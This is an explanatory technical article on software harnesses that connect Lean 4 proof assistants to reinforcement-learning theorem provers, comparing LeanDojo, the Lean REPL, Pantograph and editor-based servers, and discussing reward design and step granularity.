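# Training harnesses that connect proof assistants to reinforcement learning

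## What stands between a prover and a proof assistant

In machine theorem proving, a training harness is the software that connects a learned model (the prover) to a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. The prover proposes all or part of a proof. The harness passes the proposal to the proof assistant, reads the result, and returns an observation and, during training, a reward. Because a proof assistant can check a formal proof mechanically, without a human marker, it gives reinforcement learning plentiful and fairly trustworthy feedback. But the prover learns only from what the harness returns, and harnesses differ a good deal in what they return.

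### Lean, Mathlib and tactics

Well-known proof assistants include Coq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean. Much of the recent work on learned provers uses Lean 4, the current major version. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and its proof is a term (an expression) of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

Most proofs rely on earlier definitions and theorems, which are called premises. Lean's users maintain a shared library of these, Mathlib. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a paper on a small open prover, reports that Mathlib holds more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. The Lean environment consists of the definitions and theorems loaded at a given moment. Every command that Lean processes can change it, so the same proof text may succeed in one environment and fail in another.

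Writing proof terms by hand is slow, so people mostly write tactics. A tactic is a command that acts on a goal, which is a statement still to be proved together with the hypotheses available for it. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, Lean's official manual, a tactic either fails or replaces the goal with a list of new goals. If the list is empty, the tactic has closed the goal. The proof state consists of all the goals open at one point in the proof and everything that earlier tactics have filled in. Tactics take arguments and combine into larger tactics, and users can define new ones, which is why *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) describes the action space as unbounded. A prover therefore has to write each tactic as text, rather than choose from a list of legal moves as a chess program does.

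### One short proof

*Pantograph* (2024), a paper that introduces an interface to Lean 4, illustrates a difficulty with goals using the theorem that some natural number x satisfies 2x + 5 ≤ 10. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 all do. A complete Lean proof might run as follows.

```lean
theorem small_x : ∃ x : Nat, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10 := by
  apply Exists.intro
  case w => exact 2
  decide
```

The word `by` introduces tactics. Before the first tactic runs, the proof state has no hypotheses and one goal, the statement to be proved, which appears after `⊢`.

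```
⊢ ∃ x, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10
```

The lemma `Exists.intro` proves an existence claim from two ingredients, a particular value and a proof that the value has the required property. Applying it without naming a value leaves both ingredients open:

```
case h
⊢ 2 * ?w + 5 ≤ 10

case w
⊢ Nat
```

The first goal is to prove a statement about a natural number, and the second is to supply that number. Until the number is chosen, Lean writes `?w` in its place. This symbol is a metavariable, a placeholder that an expression must fill before the proof is complete. The two goals are coupled because `?w` links them, so solving one changes the other. The tactic `case w => exact 2` selects the goal named `w` and supplies the number 2, leaving one goal.

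```
case h
⊢ 2 * 2 + 5 ≤ 10
```

The tactic `decide` proves this by computing that 9 ≤ 10, which leaves no goals. But Lean can also accept a tactic that leaves a goal no one can prove. If the prover had supplied 3, Lean would have accepted the tactic because 3 is a natural number, and the remaining goal would have been `2 * 3 + 5 ≤ 10`, which is false.

According to Lean's manual, the tactic `exists` supplies a value and then tries a few trivial ways of finishing the proof, so `exists 2` can complete a proof in a single step. The number of steps in a proof therefore depends on how much each tactic does, which makes it a poor measure of difficulty.

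Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, which closes any goal, true or false, and produces only a warning. People use it to outline a proof before filling in the details. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* notes that the command `#print axioms` exposes these gaps, because every use of `sorry` rests on an axiom named `sorryAx`. A harness that checks only for error messages would accept the single word `sorry` just as it accepts the three lines above.

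### Elaborator and kernel

Lean handles a proof in two parts, the elaborator and the kernel. The elaborator turns what the user writes into complete terms of Lean's core language, running tactics and inferring what the user left implicit. As it runs, it records proof states and other details in a side table of info trees, which editors and some harnesses use to recover the goals at each line. The kernel is a small type checker that then confirms that the finished term follows the rules of the type theory, without using the tactics that produced it. In the example, the term is `Exists.intro` applied to the number 2 and a proof of the inequality.

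This division explains why researchers trust Lean to check proofs. Tactics are complicated programs, and users constantly add new ones, but a faulty tactic can only produce a bad term, which the kernel rejects. Lean's manual warns that Lean is an open system and that badly written code could add unchecked material to its environment, so a separate tool exists to run a compiled file's contents through the kernel again. The guarantee covers only terms that the kernel has checked. In tactic-by-tactic interaction, "no goals left" comes from the elaborator, so the harness builder must ensure that a kernel check follows.

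### How rewards reach the prover

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, then making the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The policy is the prover viewed as a probability distribution over the next piece of text, given what it has been shown. A rollout is one attempt by the prover at one theorem. The reward is a number assigned to that attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual choice in theorem proving as a binary success signal on completed proofs.

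Some systems also reward shorter proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, does this. Kripner and Straka follow AlphaProof's design. Their reward is the negative depth of the finished proof tree, so when a tactic splits a goal in two, only the deeper branch lowers the reward. The prover still receives no reward until it finishes the proof.

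The simplest way to learn from such rewards is to train on the successful proofs. NanoProof samples theorems from a large collection, attempts them, and stores every successful proof. It then trains the prover on steps drawn from that store, mixed with some human-written proofs. Failed attempts are never stored, but if a theorem remains unproved after a set number of tries, the system samples it less often. When the harness rejects a correct proof, the prover therefore can't train on it, and if the system finds no other proof, it eventually samples that theorem less often too.

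Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes use of failures as well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical questions in ordinary language. The older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this second model. The prover makes a group of *G* attempts at the same theorem, the attempts receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

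$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. To keep the changes small, the training objective caps how much one update can gain from shifting the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference model. DeepSeekMath scored attempts with a learned reward model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) replaces that model with the Lean proof assistant, giving a reward of 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it does not.

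One wrong verdict can reverse the training signal for a proof. Suppose the prover makes eight attempts and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. Now suppose one of the correct proofs runs slowly, and the harness cuts it off and scores it as a failure. The mean falls to 0.25, and the slow proof gets −0.58. Training now pushes the prover away from a valid proof and reinforces the other two correct attempts more strongly, since their advantage rises to +1.73.

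If the slow proof was the only correct one of the eight, all the rewards are zero, and so is their standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so every advantage is zero. The prover learns nothing from the theorem in that round, just as if all eight attempts had been wrong.

Wrongly rejecting a correct proof during evaluation only lowers the model's score, but the same mistake during training changes the model itself. Switching to a better harness later does not undo that change.

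Kim and Yun train on the elaborator's record of each tactic as well as the binary verdict on the whole proof. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error receive one score, and the failing tactic and everything after it receive another. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from these scores and uses the result to adjust the advantage at the first token of each tactic. With 64 attempts per problem, it raised the prover STP-Lean's score from 56.7% to 59.2% on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems, but the score on the ProofNet benchmark barely changed (19.1% before, 19.0% after). These figures compare the trained model with its starting point, so they don't separate the effect of finer feedback from that of extra training. Kim and Yun claim that their method beats training on the verdict alone in most settings.

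### Five choices that define a harness

Anyone who builds a harness has to settle five things.

1. **The move.** In tactic mode the prover sends one tactic and waits for the new proof state, which makes the example above a conversation of three exchanges. In whole-proof mode the prover sends all three lines at once and gets a verdict with messages. The amount of text that the prover commits to before it hears back is the step granularity.

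2. **The saved state.** A prover that has tried 3 for `?w` and hit a dead end needs the earlier proof state back. The harness can keep old states in memory, write them to storage (serialization), or run the proof again from the top. Whole-proof mode avoids most of this trouble, since every attempt begins from the bare theorem.

3. **The limits.** Some tactics run for minutes or never stop. A harness can impose a timeout in clock time, or a budget in heartbeats, Lean's internal unit of work. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds in all their GRPO runs, which turns any valid proof that needs 16 into a failure.

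4. **The observation.** The prover may see the open goals, the error messages, both, or only a yes or no.

5. **The acceptance test.** Somebody has to define "proved". An absence of errors is not enough, as `sorry` shows. Kripner and Straka came across invalid proofs that the software beneath their own interface had accepted, and they now export each proof that NanoProof finds as standalone Lean code and verify it separately.

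Together these choices determine the prover's learning problem. For Kripner and Straka, the state is the list of open goals, the action is a tactic, and Lean computes the next state. Kim and Yun also treat each tactic as an action, but their state is the proof text written so far. The next state is that text with the new tactic appended, so Lean affects only the reward. Kripner and Straka object that without feedback, a prover has to predict how the goals change as well as choose the tactics. That is a fair description, but how much this hinders a large language model is an empirical question, and some of the strongest recent provers write whole proofs.

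### Harnesses before Lean 4

Researchers wrapped proof assistants for learning systems before the present tools existed, though the early examples are now mostly of historical interest. Yang and colleagues list HOList for HOL Light, CoqGym for Coq, PISA for Isabelle and lean-gym for Lean. CoqGym already had several features that later tools share. According to *Pantograph*, it stored proofs as trees, let a program execute tactics, and could write proof terms out in a plain-text format. OpenAI's GPT-f began with Metamath, another formal system. PACT brought the approach to Lean, and a successor used lean-gym to train a prover by expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a prover on its own successful proofs. Lean-gym worked with Lean 3 and sometimes rejected correct proofs. Lean 4 is not backward-compatible with Lean 3, so it needed new interfaces. Much of the later work uses LeanDojo, the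 Lean REPL and Pantograph.

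## How the main interfaces work: LeanDojo, the Lean REPL, Pantograph and editor-based servers

Lean can run a prover's text as a tactic only when the right definitions are loaded and the right goals are open. The main interfaces differ in how they set this up. LeanDojo opens a session inside the theorem's source file, while the Lean REPL keeps numbered Lean environments and proof states that a client can return to. Pantograph holds the proof states itself and calls Lean's tactic code on them. Editor-based servers use the same connection to Lean that a human's editor uses.

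### LeanDojo: a session inside the source file

LeanDojo begins by tracing a repository, which means running Lean over the whole codebase and recording what the source text leaves out. Yang and colleagues record which files import which, a syntax tree for each file, the proof state before and after every tactic, and where each premise is defined and used. Premises are harder to record because people usually write a short name such as `mod_self` and rely on Lean to infer the full name, `nat.mod_self`. For Lean 3, they patched Lean's elaborator to record that inference. They used the patched Lean only to extract data, so a mistake in the patch could not affect proof checking. Their trace of the October 2023 version of Lean 4's Mathlib contains 102,514 theorems with proofs and 213,067 tactics.

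A prover can learn from these records by imitation. LeanDojo also needs them for interaction, since they give the exact position of each proof in its file. LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo* shows what happens next. The program writes a temporary copy of the file, cuts out the human proof, and puts a special tactic called `lean_dojo_repl` in its place. If the theorem about 2x + 5 ≤ 10 stood in a traced repository, the relevant part of the copy would look like this:

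```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 0 in
theorem small_x : ∃ x : Nat, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10 := by
  lean_dojo_repl
  sorry
```

The first line turns off Lean's own limit on computation for this theorem. The `sorry` at the end closes any goal that remains when the session ends. LeanDojo then runs Lean on the copy. Lean loads the imports and processes the file from the top until it reaches the special tactic, which prints the initial proof state and waits for input. Yang and colleagues call this step `initialize(theorem)`. Opening a `Dojo` object in Python performs it.

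From here on the prover uses one call, `run_tac(state, tactic)`. The Python side turns the call into a line of JSON, a common text format for structured data, and writes it to the waiting Lean process:

```json
{"sid": 0, "cmd": "apply Exists.intro"}
```

The number after `sid` identifies the proof state in which the tactic should run. Lean runs the tactic and prints a line containing the new state's number, its goals as text, and any error. The Python code converts that line into one of four results: a new proof state, a finished proof (if the goals text is "no goals"), a Lean error, or `ProofGivenUp` (if Lean reports that the proof contains `sorry`). Because each request specifies a starting state, the prover can backtrack by passing an earlier state's number.

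LeanDojo's code raises an exception instead of returning one of these four results when an interaction times out or the Lean process runs out of memory. Yang and colleagues, however, describe a timeout as an ordinary error state. A training loop built on LeanDojo has to catch these exceptions and assign them a reward. The default timeout is 600 seconds per interaction, which is very long for a training run with thousands of attempts.

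Yang and colleagues designed LeanDojo to run the session inside the original file, where the surrounding code is already in place. The meaning of a short name depends on that code, including which namespace (a named group of definitions) the theorem sits in. Lean-gym rebuilt this context separately, got parts of it subtly wrong, and rejected correct proofs as a result.

In tactic mode, LeanDojo can work only on theorems already in a traced repository, which is awkward for a system that trains on large numbers of newly generated statements. A separate command mode avoids this restriction by accepting whole Lean commands at a chosen line of a file. The code also rejects some theorems, such as those that use the keyword `where`. LeanDojo's *Limitations and Caveats* also lists proofs written as terms, proofs that mix terms with tactics, and all theorems in Lean's own repository as unsupported.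 The lack of support for term proofs matters least for a prover that chooses its own proof, since the tactic `exact` accepts any term.

### The Lean REPL: numbered environments and proof states

The Lean REPL is a small program that reads JSON from standard input and writes JSON to standard output. It needs no tracing and no source file. Morrison (2023) announced it that April in *REPL for Lean 4*, calling it "primitive". That version ran whole commands and reported the goal at a `sorry` used in place of a tactic, but it could not apply a tactic to the goal. Tactic mode came later, and the project's documentation, *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, still labels it experimental.

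In command mode, the client sends any Lean command, such as a definition or a theorem with its proof. The REPL returns Lean's messages and a number that identifies the resulting environment. A later request can include that number to continue from that environment. The client can import Mathlib once and then test every candidate proof from the same environment, without definitions from one attempt carrying over to the next. Only a request without an environment number may contain imports.

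Tactic mode starts from a command with a gap in it. For the running example, the client would send:

```json
{"cmd": "theorem small_x : ∃ x : Nat, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10 := by sorry"}
```

The reply, without the fields that give line and column positions, would be:

```json
{"sorries": [{"proofState": 0, "goal": "⊢ ∃ x, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10"}],
 "messages": [{"severity": "warning", "data": "declaration uses 'sorry'"}],
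 "env": 0}
```

The REPL has turned the gap into proof state 0, and the client can now send tactics. Each request in the listing below is directly above its reply.

```json
{"tactic": "apply Exists.intro", "proofState": 0}
{"proofState": 1, "goals": ["case h\n⊢ 2 * ?w + 5 ≤ 10", "case w\n⊢ Nat"]}

{"tactic": "case w => exact 3", "proofState": 1}
{"proofState": 2, "goals": ["case h\n⊢ 2 * 3 + 5 ≤ 10"]}

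{"tactic": "case w => exact 2", "proofState": 1}
{"proofState": 3, "goals": ["case h\n⊢ 2 * 2 + 5 ≤ 10"]}

{"tactic": "decide", "proofState": 3}
{"proofState": 4, "goals": []}
```

The prover tries 3, which leaves a false goal, so it goes back by sending its next tactic to state 1. State 2 stays available. The REPL can also save environments and proof states to disk.

An empty list of goals means the proof state is complete, but according to the REPL's documentation, a client can do nothing with that state because the REPL cannot yet put the tactics back in place of the original `sorry`. The client has to assemble the full proof and send it through command mode, where the kernel also checks it. Whole-proof mode avoids this problem because the prover's output is already a complete command.

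There is also a file mode, which runs an entire file and can list each tactic with the goals present before it ran. This is enough to collect simple training data without LeanDojo's tracing, though the documented output contains no information about premises.

Users of the REPL must handle installation and process management themselves. LeanInteract, a Python package, automates much of this work. It sets up Lean, creates temporary projects with chosen dependencies, starts the REPL, and lets a program send a command with a call such as `server.run(Command(cmd="..."))`. To run more work in parallel, users usually start more REPL processes, each of which needs its own memory. LeanInteract's documentation advises users whose systems crash to run fewer processes or add memory. Servers such as the Kimina Lean Server manage many REPL processes at once.

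Mismatched Lean versions also cause problems. Soon after Morrison's announcement, a user tried to import part of Mathlib in the REPL, which crashed and produced a 621-megabyte memory dump. He had built the REPL with a Lean version from March 2023, while Mathlib had moved to one from April. Copying Mathlib's version file into the REPL's folder solved the problem. To deal with such mismatches, LeanInteract's developers maintain a fork that adds new REPL features to older versions of Lean. Their documentation lists supported versions from 4.8.0-rc1 to 4.27.0-rc1.

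### Pantograph: direct calls to Lean's tactic evaluator

Pantograph's developers designed it as an interface for machines, after considering and rejecting the Language Server Protocol (LSP), a standard that editors use to communicate with Lean and many other programming languages. An LSP client requests information about a position in a file, such as the goals at line 3, column 2. An editor can get the position from the user's cursor, but a search program has no cursor and would have to calculate positions and update them each time it changed the text. *Pantograph* calls these positions redundant data. It also criticizes LSP for offering no simple way to extract training data about tactics, or to sketch a proof and leave the gaps to automation.

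The first complaint stems from a mismatch between source files and proof search. A source file contains one version of a proof, written for readers and final checking, whereas a search contains many unfinished versions, including dead ends and branches that the prover may revisit. Pantograph works with the search directly and stores each version as a set of metavariables, some filled and some still open.

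Pantograph is written in Lean and has three interfaces: a Python package called PyPantograph, a REPL, and a library that programs can call through C's function interface. All three run tactics through the Lean function `Elab.Tactic.evalTactic`. This function belongs to the elaborator, as `Elab` suggests, although the paper *Pantograph* describes it as part of the kernel. The kernel therefore still needs to check the finished term.

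In the running example, the client gives Pantograph the statement and receives a proof state with one goal. The client then sends `apply Exists.intro`. Pantograph restores the stored state, passes the tactic to the evaluator, and returns the two resulting goals, indicating that `?w` couples them. The client can choose which goal to work on next. If the tactic fails, the client gets the same error message that a person would see in an editor.

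So far this closely resembles the Lean REPL's tactic mode, but Pantograph also lets a client submit an expression with holes instead of a tactic. In the running example, the client could submit `Exists.intro` applied to 2 and a hole, and Pantograph would return the hole as a new goal, 2 * 2 + 5 ≤ 10. This suits Lean well because human proofs often mix terms and tactics.

Pantograph can also run some long tactics a piece at a time. One is `calc`, which proves a relation through a chain of intermediate steps. Given the goal a + b = b + c, a client can submit only the first step, a + b = a + a, and get back the remaining goal, a + a = b + c. That goal is false in general, but the client can see it before submitting another step. Pantograph can also run `conv`, which rewrites a chosen part of an expression, in pieces. According to *Pantograph*, LeanDojo can run `conv` and `calc` only as complete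 blocks and does not support `have`, the tactic that introduces an intermediate claim.

With `have` and `sorry`, a prover can write an outline first and fill it in later. Pantograph finds every `sorry` in a piece of Lean code and returns each one as a goal. Its developers built a simple system in which GPT-4o wrote proof outlines and three of Lean's automatic tactics tried to fill the gaps. It proved 28.4% of the miniF2F test problems with three outlines per problem and 14.7% with one. The experiment shows that the feature works in practice, but the developers didn't test whether Pantograph finds more proofs than another interface would.

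The Pantograph paper claims that Pantograph is faster than LeanDojo but gives no timings. It attributes the speed to writing everything in Lean and avoiding dependencies such as Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The later LeanDojo code launches Lean directly, without Docker, so that difference no longer applies.

When a proof is complete, the client can ask Pantograph for the full proof term and add it to the Lean environment as a lemma for later proofs. The Lean REPL's tactic mode lacks this final step. Pantograph's developers say that a major change in Lean's version requires a good deal of engineering, because Pantograph depends on so many of Lean's internals.

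### Editor-based servers and tools for agents

Other developers kept LSP but wrote libraries that handle its inconvenient parts. *leanclient* (Dressler, 2025), a Python package, wraps the language server that Lean's build tool starts with the command `lake serve`. A program can use it to open a Lean file, edit the text, and request goals or errors. According to its API documentation, each call waits until the language server responds, so the program never has to match late responses to earlier requests.

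Suppose that the three-tactic proof of the running example is saved in a file called `SmallX.lean`, with the theorem statement on the first line. The request for the goals just before `case w => exact 2` would be:

```python
client.get_goal("SmallX.lean", line=2, character=2)
```

LSP counts lines from zero, so `line=2` means the third line of the file. The response contains the two goals that `apply Exists.intro` created. To try 3 instead of 2, the program edits the text and sends another request. If it inserts a new line higher up, every later position moves down by one line. Pantograph's developers wanted to avoid having to keep track of these shifts.

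But the file always holds the proof in the form Lean will finally check, with its imports and namespaces in place, and any tactic that works in an editor works here too. The wrapper adds little time, since a program using leanclient typically spends more than 95% of its time waiting. Leanclient can also process files in parallel on all of a computer's cores.

Language-model agents now use this approach too. An agent here is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for offering such tools to an agent. Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp uses it to offer leanclient's functions, and several more, to general coding agents such as Claude Code. The project's *Lean Theorem Prover MCP* lists tools for reading goals and error messages, running code, building a Lean project, and searching Mathlib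 for useful theorems.

One of its tools, `lean_multi_attempt`, comes close to what a proof-search program needs. The agent names a line in a file and supplies several candidates to try there. With `exact 2` and `exact 3` as candidates for `?w`, the agent would see the goal left by each and could immediately discard 3. By default, the request goes from the agent to lean-lsp-mcp, then through leanclient to Lean's language server, and the result returns along the same path.

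lean-lsp-mcp can run these attempts faster if the user installs the Lean REPL in the project. It places a `sorry` at the chosen line, obtains a proof state, and runs every candidate from that state in the REPL's tactic mode. Its documentation gives a speedup of about five times but doesn't describe the test. The figure still supports the view of Pantograph's developers that LSP is a clumsy way to try many tactics at one point. The REPL has to match the project's version of Lean, and if lean-lsp-mcp can't find it, the attempts go through LSP as before.

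Lean Beam, an experimental project, extends LSP. Its main addition, `runAt`, lets a client try a tactic at a position it supplies in a saved file, without having to edit the file and restore it after each attempt. Clients can send several trials at the same time, from a command line or through MCP. Axiom's hosted service AXLE also offers Lean tools through MCP.

Most of these servers suit an agent that is repairing or extending a real Lean project. They return information such as goals, warnings and search results, so anyone training a prover through them still has to define an acceptance test and turn its result into a reward. Lean-lsp-mcp also gives the agent access to local files and, for some searches, to the network, which is a security problem during training. Its documentation recommends a container for users who need stricter isolation.

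### The interfaces compared

The table compares the interfaces on four points. For the first three, running more attempts in parallel generally means starting more Lean processes.

| Interface | Unit of interaction | Supported tactics | Parallel use | Dependence on Lean's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanDojo | One tactic in a traced theorem, or one command | Tactic proofs; `conv` and `calc` only as whole blocks | One Lean process per session | Lean 4.3.0-rc2 or later; older versions need a legacy branch |
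| Lean REPL | A command, a file, or one tactic | Anything Lean accepts in command mode; experimental tactic mode | Several REPL processes, which LeanInteract or a server can manage | Must match the project's version |
| Pantograph | One tactic or expression, applied to a chosen goal | Tactics, including `have` and `let`; `conv` and `calc` piece by piece | Several processes; the client must combine their results | Each release targets one version |
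| leanclient | A position in a file | Anything that works in an editor | Batches of files on all cores | Uses the project's own language server |
| lean-lsp-mcp | A tool call, often with a file and line | Anything that works in an editor | Several candidates in one call | Uses the project's own language server; the optional REPL must match |

A system that generates whole proofs needs little more than the REPL's command mode. Tactic-by-tactic search needs a more capable interface, because it constantly returns to earlier states and may work on several goals separately. In principle, Pantograph suits this use best. LeanDojo is strongest at extracting data from existing proofs, and its developers' successor project now uses Pantograph for search and LeanDojo for data extraction.

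### Where the tools stand in 2026

That successor is *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), which combines tools that researchers previously had to install and connect themselves. The original LeanDojo library's documentation now labels it deprecated and directs all new projects to LeanDojo-v2. The new version still uses LeanDojo's tracing code to extract theorems, proof states and premises from a repository, but it uses Pantograph to run tactics and conduct the proof search.

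In this search, each proof state is a point in a graph and each successful tactic is a link from one state to the next. The prover can explore the graph depth first, following one line as far as it goes, or with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses earlier results to decide where to look next. A tactic that fails leaves the state unchanged. Once the search reaches a state with no goals, the program extracts the shortest route to it. That route is guaranteed to be the shortest only within the part of the graph that the search has explored, although Hsiang and colleagues say this method ensures a proof of minimal length.

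LeanDojo-v2 also lets a model write a complete proof at once. It can train models on human proofs to predict the next tactic from the proof state, or train them by reinforcement learning with GRPO or PPO. Users supply their own reward function, which might test for correct syntax or for a successful proof. The published GRPO example uses a placeholder function that gives every attempt a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The example shows how to start the trainer, but users still have to connect the result of Lean's proof check to the reward.

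Pantograph's developers were keeping pace with Lean in the spring of 2026. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, lists four releases between 9 February and 26 April, for Lean 4.26.0, 4.27.0, 4.28.0 and 4.29.1. Compatibility is still fragile, since the third release failed to build in Reservoir's own test on the Lean version it targeted. Projects that depend on Pantograph, including LeanDojo-v2, may have to wait for a compatible release before moving to a new Lean version.

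Many other tools are still built on the Lean REPL, whose version tags follow Lean's releases. The editor-based tools have also developed quickly. Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp had reached version 0.26.2 by 2026, though it was still labelled a beta-stage research tool. Its documentation lists several systems that use it, including Ax-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent. Lean Beam is at an earlier stage, and its developers support only the Lean versions they have validated.

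## Step granularity: one tactic, a block, or a whole proof

LeanDojo, the Lean REPL and Pantograph can all return feedback after a single tactic, but many provers write far more than one tactic before getting feedback. When steps are large, one mistake can spoil a lot of work. Small steps avoid this, but they need an interface that can run them and a prover that can judge whether an accepted step was worth taking.

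### From one tactic to a whole file

The smallest step a prover usually takes is one tactic. In the theorem about 2x + 5 ≤ 10, for example, the prover sends the single line `apply Exists.intro` and then receives the two goals that line leaves.

A block is a group of tactics with one purpose, typically a `have` statement and its proof. The prover writes both the statement and the proof before getting feedback on either. LeanInteract's *Tactic Mode* documentation explains that a client can send a block through the REPL by putting several tactics in parentheses, which Lean then runs as one. Poiroux (2025), in the Lean community forum thread *REPL*, calls proof blocks "probably a good intermediate" between single tactics and whole proofs.

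A sketch states intermediate claims and leaves their proofs as `sorry`. The one below adapts an example from *Pantograph*.

```lean
theorem zero_swap (n : Nat) : n + 0 = 0 + n := by
  have h : n + 0 = n := sorry
  sorry
```

Pantograph turns the gaps into two goals. One is to prove n + 0 = n, and the other is to prove the theorem with that fact as a hypothesis. The prover has chosen a plan but hasn't yet proved any of it. At this point Lean can confirm that each claim is well-formed, but not that it is true.

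When a step is a whole proof, the prover writes all of it before getting any feedback. That feedback can still be detailed, because Lean attaches each error to a position in the text.

An agent can also edit a file. An edit may be as small as one character or as large as a new lemma with its proof, and a later edit can undo it. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* describes a prover that edits and revises files over a very long attempt.

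### The case for short steps

Suppose that a proof needs ten tactics, and that the prover has an even chance of writing the right one each time. A whole-proof attempt succeeds only if all ten are right:

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

That is about 0.1%. Eight attempts raise the chance to $1-(1-0.5^{10})^8$, or about 0.8%.

Now let the prover send one tactic at a time, with up to eight tries at each step, and suppose that the harness reports at once whether the tactic was right. A step fails only if all eight tries fail, so the chance of completing the proof is:

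$$(1-0.5^{8})^{10} \approx 0.96$$

The prover also writes fewer tactics, about twenty at two tries per step, compared with eighty in eight whole proofs. It would need about 3,300 whole-proof attempts to reach 96%. Each failed whole proof discards its correct steps along with the wrong ones, whereas in tactic mode the prover keeps every correct step and retries only the current one.

The calculation favours short steps less if the proof is short. If powerful tactics cut the same proof to three steps, a whole-proof attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, and eight attempts succeed 66% of the time. The calculation also assumes that tries are independent. A prover that gets nine steps right every time but never produces the lemma needed for the tenth will fail in both modes, however many tries it has.

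### Accepted tactics that lead nowhere

The most generous assumption is that the feedback is perfect. Lean's feedback shows only whether a tactic ran, and a tactic can run without being right.

Suppose that half of the prover's tactics are right, a quarter fail in Lean, and a quarter run but lead to a dead end. If the prover keeps the first tactic that Lean accepts, it chooses correctly two times out of three. Over ten steps, its chance of success is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, instead of 96%. With eight complete runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 13%. If Lean accepted every wrong tactic, its feedback would be useless, and a single run's chance of success would fall back to 0.1%.

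A prover can backtrack, but it first has to identify a goal as probably hopeless, and Lean displays hopeless and promising goals in the same way. Tree search deals with this by keeping several branches open, which means doing extra work on the bad ones.

Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. Their prover took the equation as a hypothesis, substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic that decides statements of linear integer arithmetic. Lean accepted every step before `omega`, but those steps had brought the proof no closer to a goal that `omega` could handle, because the goal still contained an unknown function and claims about all integers.

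The ten-step calculation shows how much perfect feedback could help. How much of that benefit a real prover gets depends on how often Lean rejects a bad tactic and how well the prover can judge the remaining goals.

### Moves that an interface cannot express

Some interfaces also restrict which tactics the prover can use. In *Kimina Lean Server*, Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025) present a proof-checking server built on the Lean REPL. They say in an appendix that the REPL doesn't natively support multi-line `have` and `let` (which introduces a local definition), `calc` or `conv`. In the main text, they say only that tactic mode doesn't always support these tactics.

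The milder claim fits the current documentation better. A June 2026 copy of *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4* lists no forbidden tactics, though it doesn't state that these four work either. It does say that a client may use `sorry` in tactic mode and will get back a separate proof state for each gap. A prover should therefore be able to send `have h : n + 0 = n := sorry` as one move and prove the claim afterwards. LeanInteract warns that tactic mode may still reject some valid proofs. The REPL's support for these tactics is best regarded as unreliable, and anyone who trains through tactic mode should test them on their installed version.

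The criticisms of LeanDojo in *Pantograph* concern three of the same tactics. The paper describes one of them, `have`, as unsupported but gives no failing example. LeanDojo passes the prover's text to Lean as a tactic, so it isn't obvious why a `have` with its proof attached would fail. Pantograph's developers may have meant LeanDojo's stated lack of support for proofs that mix tactics with terms, since `have` often contains a term. The criticisms are out of date for new projects, since the provers that Hsiang and colleagues built for LeanDojo-v2 run their tactics through Pantograph.

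Each of these tactics supports a familiar way of writing mathematics, such as proving a fact before using it. If the interface runs `calc` only as a whole, the prover has to write the entire chain of relations before it gets feedback on the first one.

*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's tutorial, illustrates the need for `conv` with the goal a(bc) = a(cb). Rewriting with the commutativity of multiplication turns this into (bc)a = a(cb), because Lean applies the rule to the first product it finds. `conv` lets the user select the inner product and swap b and c there. It can also rewrite inside function definitions within an expression.

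Dos Santos and colleagues include a proof that depends on both `have` and `conv`. Given abc = 1, and that 1 + a + ab is not zero, the task is to prove:

$$\frac{a}{ab+a+1}+\frac{b}{bc+b+1}+\frac{c}{ca+c+1}=1$$

The proof uses `have` to establish that a and b are not zero. It then uses `conv` to select the second fraction and multiply its top and bottom by a, and does the same to the third fraction with ab. Replacing abc with 1 makes the denominators equal, and the rest is routine.

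An interface that could run neither `have` nor `conv` would rule out this proof, although the prover could in principle still prove the theorem by supplying a complete proof term through `exact`. But such a term is hard to write, and a model that learned from human proofs will keep trying `have` and `conv`. The harness would score those attempts as failures during training, and the prover would learn to avoid a good style of proof.

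Whole-proof mode has none of these restrictions, and a harness can still recover the individual steps. Dos Santos and colleagues do this with Lean's info trees. Lean's record of a `have` statement includes the tactics that prove its claim, so it overlaps with the records of those tactics. Their software adjusts the boundaries until each piece of text belongs to only one step, then pairs every step with the goals before and after it. In the example, the first step ends at the claim that abc is not zero, and the next step begins the proof of that claim. This produces tactic-level training data for all the styles above, but only after the prover has written the whole proof.

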